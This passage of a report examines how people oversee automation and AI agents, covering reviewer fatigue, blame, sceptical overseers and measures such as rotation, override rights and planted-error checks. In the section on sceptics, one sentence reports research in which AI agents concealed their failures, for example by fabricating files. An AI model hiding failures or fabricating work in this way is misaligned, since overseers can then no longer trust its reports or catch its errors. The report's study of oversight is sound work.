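*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives a general method for calculating the best criterion from the frequency of signals, the observer's sensitivity and the value of each outcome. In this example, if correct decisions carry no penalty, an overseer should favor neither response (c = 0) only when missing a harmful action is 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. If a miss is less bad than that, the overseer should require more evidence before stopping an action.

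Few employers would tolerate 198 wrongful stops a day, so the suspicious overseer would probably come under pressure to stop fewer actions. If a manager allowed no more than about 20 wrongful stops a day and the overseer's sensitivity stayed the same (d' = 2.72), the hit rate would fall from 0.97 to about 0.75. Over ten days, the overseer would miss about 25 harmful actions instead of 3. The withdrawn overseer has similar results, but here the manager's demand would cause them, even if the overseer is not tired, distressed or any less suspicious.

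If each stop takes two minutes to explain, the suspicious overseer also spends almost seven hours of an eight-hour day on explanations. That leaves about 4 seconds to review each action, compared with 22 seconds for the attentive overseer. A hit rate of 0.97 would be hard to maintain at that speed.

Fatigue could make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as they receive more requests, and finds that sending them more of an agent's actions to review can make the result less safe. The model did not involve human reviewers, so it cannot show how quickly real people reach that point. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before a failure reveals it.

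### Blame without control

When a harmful action gets through, the overseer is an obvious person to blame. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) cites Madeleine Elish's observation that people often take most of the blame even when the system is poorly designed. The paper still recommends keeping a person in charge, partly because it makes clear who is accountable. Holding that person accountable is fair only if they have enough control to prevent the harm.

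Many philosophers connect responsibility with control. Under the definition that Sterz and colleagues use, people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Overseers who could not have recognized a harmful action, or could not have stopped it, are by this definition not morally responsible for letting it through, even if their job description makes them answerable for it.

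*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes the related idea of meaningful human control, which became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based their version on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Suppose a nurse has good reasons to doubt an alert but follows it because the hospital gives no alternative. The nurse's reasons don't affect the outcome, so the hospital seems more responsible for the decision than the nurse.

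Responsibility is harder to judge when an operator fears punishment. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive ones. For the Washington train controller who feared for his job, overruling the system was very unattractive but arguably a real option, so he may have had some responsibility. However, his epistemic access was limited because he had the impression that train T-111 was slowing. The managers also had more power than he did, because they could have changed the rule. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, so blaming the managers does not require clearing the controller completely.

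Moral and legal responsibility differ, and an employer may discipline an overseer who had little real control. The EU AI Act does not settle where the overseer's responsibility ends. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized the draft law for giving little emphasis to overseers' responsibilities. The final Article 14 still describes what overseers must be able to do, but not what they are responsible for if they fail.

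The prospect of blame can also change how people oversee a system. According to Sterz and colleagues, accountability may make overseers more attentive but also more stressed. If overseers have to file a report every time they override a system, they may accept output they doubt because they are not sure they could justify rejecting it.

### The case for an unwilling sceptic

Someone who distrusts a system and would rather not use it may still oversee it better than someone who trusts it. People who trust a system can become careless when nothing goes wrong for a long time. In Manchon and colleagues' driving simulator, distrustful people watched the road more, even though they could not take over.

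Suspicion is especially useful when harm is hard to see. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files. If a harmful action looks exactly like a harmless one, the overseer will stop both at the same rate. In the invented example, the suspicious overseer would stop one in five of these harmful actions and the attentive overseer one in twenty. A trusting overseer who stopped only one harmless action in a hundred would almost never catch them.

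A sceptical overseer who dislikes the system but wants to prevent harm has fitting intentions, but one who resents the whole job, or hopes the system will fail so that the employer abandons it, may let harmful actions through. Scepticism can also grow until overseers reject nearly everything and no longer tell good actions from bad. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes sceptical overseers who reject more of a machine's output with every mistake they think it has made.

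Sceptics also need someone to act on their objections. Suppose an employer gets tired of a sceptic's mistaken stops and reverses half of all the sceptic's stops without investigating. The sceptic would then prevent only about 5 of the 10 harmful actions each day, while a believer who caught 6 would prevent all 6 if the employer let every stop stand. An employer might well treat them this differently, because it is easier to take an objection seriously when it comes from someone who rarely objects.

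## Measures that could protect operators and their attention

Employers can give sceptical operators more control over the automation, address the causes of their distrust, or reduce the need for continuous monitoring. Researchers have tested several of these measures in simulators, but mostly with people who had no particular reason to distrust the system.

### Letting operators set the level of automation

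Automation can operate at levels between off and fully automatic. A system might only suggest an action, act once the operator approves, or act unless the operator objects. With adaptable automation, the operator chooses the level. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of pilots using an autopilot. With adaptive automation, the system changes the level itself, for instance when the operator seems overloaded.

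Jürgen Sauer and colleagues had 36 people run a simulated process plant for four hours, partly in noise. Some set the level of automation themselves. For others, the system changed it after particular events or when their performance slipped. No group clearly performed better, but people who set the level themselves managed the plant more actively and felt more confident. Those whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson (2025) suggests in *Teaming With Technology* that operators may see performance-based changes as a correction and worry about the system taking over when they falter.

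People seem to want some choice over the level of automation but seldom use it. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combined five experiments in which 154 people could choose from up to six levels. About 95% used one level more than half the time, usually an intermediate one, and most people rarely switched. In a similar experiment, most people chose a level that did most tasks for them but left them the decisions. Such a level might suit operators who distrust a system's decisions but are glad of its help.

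Johnson also pooled 35 studies of automation whose level could change. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, this kind of automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and the handling of failures by about 0.30, and reduced workload by about 0.50. These figures combine adaptive and adaptable systems, so they do not show how much the operator's choice contributed. They are also rough, since all three have a margin of error of exactly 0.25, which is unlikely for precise estimates.

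Adaptive automation can increase operators' workload and reduce their performance, as it did in one experiment where the system adjusted its control of the driving to the demands of the task.

### A right to override or refuse

Aircraft makers disagree about whether operators should always be able to override automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Airbus, whose automation stops pilots from making maneuvers that could damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control, with Boeing, whose automation warns pilots but lets them proceed. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, so a limit that operators cannot override is not always dangerous.

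An override is also of little use to operators who do not understand what they need to override. Pilots of the Boeing 737 Max could override its new stabilizing software, but Boeing had not explained it to them well. Two crashes linked to the software, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting people decide whether and when to see an AI agent's output, so that they can still work unaided. This would come close to a right to refuse the system, but people who distrust it mistakenly would lose its help.

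As a compromise, operators could keep using the system but have the right to escalate disputed cases to someone who can overrule it. This should make checking seem less futile if objecting is quick. In the earlier example of an aid that is wrong 40% of the time, checking saved time if more than about 10% of the errors found were corrected. If each objection also required a three-minute form, about 40% of the errors found would have to be corrected for checking to save time.

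Managers also need to uphold some objections, because Szalma and Hancock's experiment suggests that having a right to object could be worse than having none if objecting never changes anything.

### Making a system deserve trust

The most direct remedy for justified distrust is a more reliable system. It leaves operators fewer errors to catch, and in Lin's two-hour drone simulation it reduced workload and prevented a rise in worry. But high reliability encourages complacency. In another experiment with a simulated plant, 40 people worked with automation that was right either 60% or 100% of the time. People became complacent with the perfect automation, while the less reliable automation reduced their performance and self-confidence.

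Explanations might help operators decide which recommendations to doubt. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025). In the first, 73 students made 150 decisions about which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, helped by an aid whose recommendations were right 80% of the time. A detailed explanation included graphs of how the aid had scored each vehicle. If the aid had overlooked a relevant factor, such as rain, the graph lacked the symbol for it, so a careful student could spot the mistake.

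Detailed explanations made the students faster but no more accurate. Letting them choose how much detail to see did not improve accuracy either. When given the choice, they asked for the detailed version on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed hard. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with their earlier work, detailed explanations did improve accuracy and reduce workload. They also increased trust, but in some earlier studies explanations made people more likely to agree with an aid even when it was wrong.

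A visible record of the automation's past errors could give operators a factual basis for trusting or distrusting it. On a hospital ward, the record might show how many alerts were true and how many emergencies the system missed. But a short record can mislead. If 10 of the first 20 alerts were true, the long-run share of true alerts could plausibly lie between 27% and 73%. After 100 true alerts out of 200, the range narrows to between 43% and 57%. A software update could make the old record irrelevant.

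The record of a system's errors also has to include those that operators missed. If it counts only the errors they report, the system will seem to improve as operators lose faith in it and report fewer errors. An employer can avoid this by having someone independently check a random sample of cases, including those where the system raised no alarm.

Employers should not try to raise operators' trust in a system that has not proved reliable. Persuading a sceptical operator to relax could replace stress with complacency. Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot shortly before its first fatal US crash in 2016. He became so comfortable with it that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. US regulators later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse of the system apparently played a part.

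Designers could make automation seem worse than it is. The designer Donald Norman proposed a car that gives precise control but feels loose and wobbly, so that the driver stays careful. That might keep a trusting driver alert, but it would give someone who already distrusts the car another reason to worry. Drivers who discovered the trick might also stop believing real signs of trouble.

### Shorter watches

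Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that employers should design jobs around people's limited attention. They cite a review that found performance on monitoring tasks declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. They say the field has no agreed limits on how long anyone should monitor continuously, and they call for trials that compare rotation and other accommodations with attempts to improve people's attention.

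Sharpe and colleagues probably overstate how much of the decline is due to time on task. They say it explains most of the variation in performance, and they base this claim on the studies' partial eta squared values, which are often above 0.70. But in studies that test the same people repeatedly, this statistic leaves out stable differences between individuals.

They also suggest that attention may have a biological ceiling, but acknowledge that the evidence does not settle this. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, call perfect sustained attention theoretically impossible. But they also describe an experiment in which tired people recovered their initial accuracy after learning that their performance would determine how much longer they had to work, which would have been impossible if they had reached a fixed limit.

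Shorter watches make sense under either explanation of why vigilance declines. If watching uses up attention, a break lets it recover, and if people lose the will to keep trying, a short watch is easier to finish. According to Sharpe and Tyndall, air traffic control already uses vigilance research to schedule breaks, and some hospitals flag cases for a second review if staff completed them when lapses are more likely.

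If operators rotate so that each watches for 20 minutes in every hour, continuous cover takes three people, and the employer needs useful work for them during the other 40 minutes. Another monitoring task would give them little rest. Operators may also lose information about a developing problem at each handover. Adding more watchers can also reduce vigilance. Sharpe and colleagues warn that each member of a team may assume that a colleague or the AI will catch a failure.

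### More to do and less to watch

Designers can give operators a more active part in the work instead of shortening their watches. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) sorted the recommendations in influential research on automation into six approaches.

| Approach | Example | Share of studies recommending it |
|---|---|---|
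| Avoid the supervising role | Do not sell partly automated cars | Under about 5% |
| Reduce the amount of supervising | Alternate manual and automatic control | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels | Let the driver steer, with automation as a backup | Under about 20% |
| Train, select or reward operators | Award points for good supervision | About 50% |
| Support the operator's thinking | Show clearly what the automation is doing | About 70% or more |
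| Use the task and its surroundings | Let operators act at once on what they detect | About 70% or more |

These percentages show how popular each approach is among researchers, not how well it works. Individual experiments provide better evidence. In a 1996 experiment, people who temporarily got manual control back monitored the automation better afterwards than people whose task stayed automatic. Another experiment compared switching between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers warned that very short cycles disrupt work on several tasks at once.

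Operators seem to perform better when automation returns control at predictable times. In a driving simulator, people controlled the car better when it returned control on a fixed schedule than when it did so because they had looked away from the road for too long.

Another option is to automate less of the task. Griffiths and colleagues found that when the automation missed a conflict in simulated air traffic control, people resolved it more quickly if they were using a lower degree of automation. Participants in this experiment and the ones on switching were not selected for their distrust, but sceptical operators might especially value doing part of the job themselves.

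Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, advocate a "cliff-edge" principle, under which designers should keep people in active control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then automate it completely. They argue that almost-perfect automation is the most troublesome kind because people come to depend on it and are unprepared when it fails. They make an exception for small parts of a task that need little conscious thought, such as a car's traction control.

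The main objection to waiting for perfect automation is that people could die in the meantime. According to some models, automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton reply that designers can use the same technology to help drivers instead of replacing them. For example, sensors that would let a car control its own speed could instead show the driver how close the vehicle in front is.

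That reply is only partly convincing. Advice keeps the driver active, but it may prevent fewer crashes than automation would. Too many false warnings can also lead drivers to ignore the system, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. The principle is easier to defend where operators already perform well and the automation would mainly save labour.

Operators who already have too much to do need fewer cases. In Lin's one-hour simulation, the heavier workload increased distress and reduced accuracy. The invented clerk who needed 70 minutes to check and correct 100 items could do the job properly with 85 items an hour. However, cutting the workload too far can cause passive fatigue.

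### Patriot and Aegis

Two organizations can use almost the same machine and give its operators very different jobs. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot missile defense system with the Navy's Aegis. Both can track aircraft and missiles, identify threats and fire without human input, although an operator can stop them.

The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said Patriot training emphasized drills over judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of these incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and an operator approved an attack on a target that Patriot had misidentified. The operators could have refused, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the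 system.

The Navy encouraged more doubt about automation. Several sailors help to identify an aircraft, even when Aegis could do so automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be faulty. But human judgment can also fail. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian vessels, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian one.

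These cases show that a formal power to refuse is of little use if training discourages operators from using it. They also suggest that teaching operators to doubt a machine is not enough, because under stress they may disregard the machine when it is right. The cases cannot show which approach is safer, because they involve only a few incidents and the two services face different threats.

### Measures for overseeing AI agents

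Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires, sort possible solutions into six categories:

- *Strategic friction* makes overseers stop and think, for example by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's.
- *Decision design* saves their attention for decisions that need judgment. An agent might take low-risk actions without approval and present related actions together for review.
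- *Behavioral monitoring* means checking for signs of careless review, such as approvals that take no longer when the work becomes more complex.
- *Trainings and exercises* include regular practice at doing the work without AI.
- *Workload and scheduling* covers enforced breaks, rotation and sharing long or risky jobs among several people.
- *Role design* means choosing overseers with the right expertise, making sure they do not benefit from approving the agent's work, and removing output targets that discourage scrutiny.

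The paper draws most of these ideas from earlier research but does not test them on people who oversee agents. Friction mainly helps people who accept too much. For someone who already doubts every action, it may only add work, although a record of their own decision could support an objection later. Decision design could help sceptics more. If only 200 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions needed approval, an overseer would have 144 seconds for each one instead of 29, but would not see any harmful actions among the other 800.

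Behavioral monitoring has the most obvious risks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. For example, an overseer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait before clicking. Surveillance would also further reduce the autonomy of operators who already resent a compulsory system.

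Employers can measure attention more directly by planting known errors in the agent's work, but they would need to plant many. An overseer who catches only 70% of errors still has a 38% chance of catching at least eight out of ten planted errors, so a single small test could easily miss a serious decline. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, rotation or retraining, which is fairer than punishment if the job itself caused the lapse.

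### Which measures have the best evidence

The ranking below puts first the measures whose effects on monitoring or performance researchers have tested most directly.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular manual work, or less automation | Several experiments on monitoring and responses to failures | Frequent switching increases workload |
| 2 | Shorter watches and rotation | Strong evidence of decline over time, less on the best schedule | Poor handovers |
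| 3 | More reliable automation | Experiments on accuracy and workload | Complacency |
| 4 | Fewer competing tasks | An experiment on distress and accuracy | Passive fatigue |
| 5 | Explanations | Mixed experiments, with a benefit when pooled | Agreement with wrong advice |
| 6 | Adjustable automation | Experiments that found less strain but little gain in performance | Operators rarely adjust it |
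| 7 | Better rules and training | Comparisons of real cases | New habits that fail under stress |
| 8 | Rights to refuse or escalate, error records and planted errors | Mainly argument and indirect evidence | Mistaken refusals, misleading records and surveillance |

Rights to refuse or escalate rank low because the evidence for them is indirect, not because they have failed. A hospital could test a right to escalate with the same staggered design as the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts. To find out whether the right improved attention, researchers would need to record how many deteriorating patients nurses noticed without an alert, as well as how many alerts they answered.
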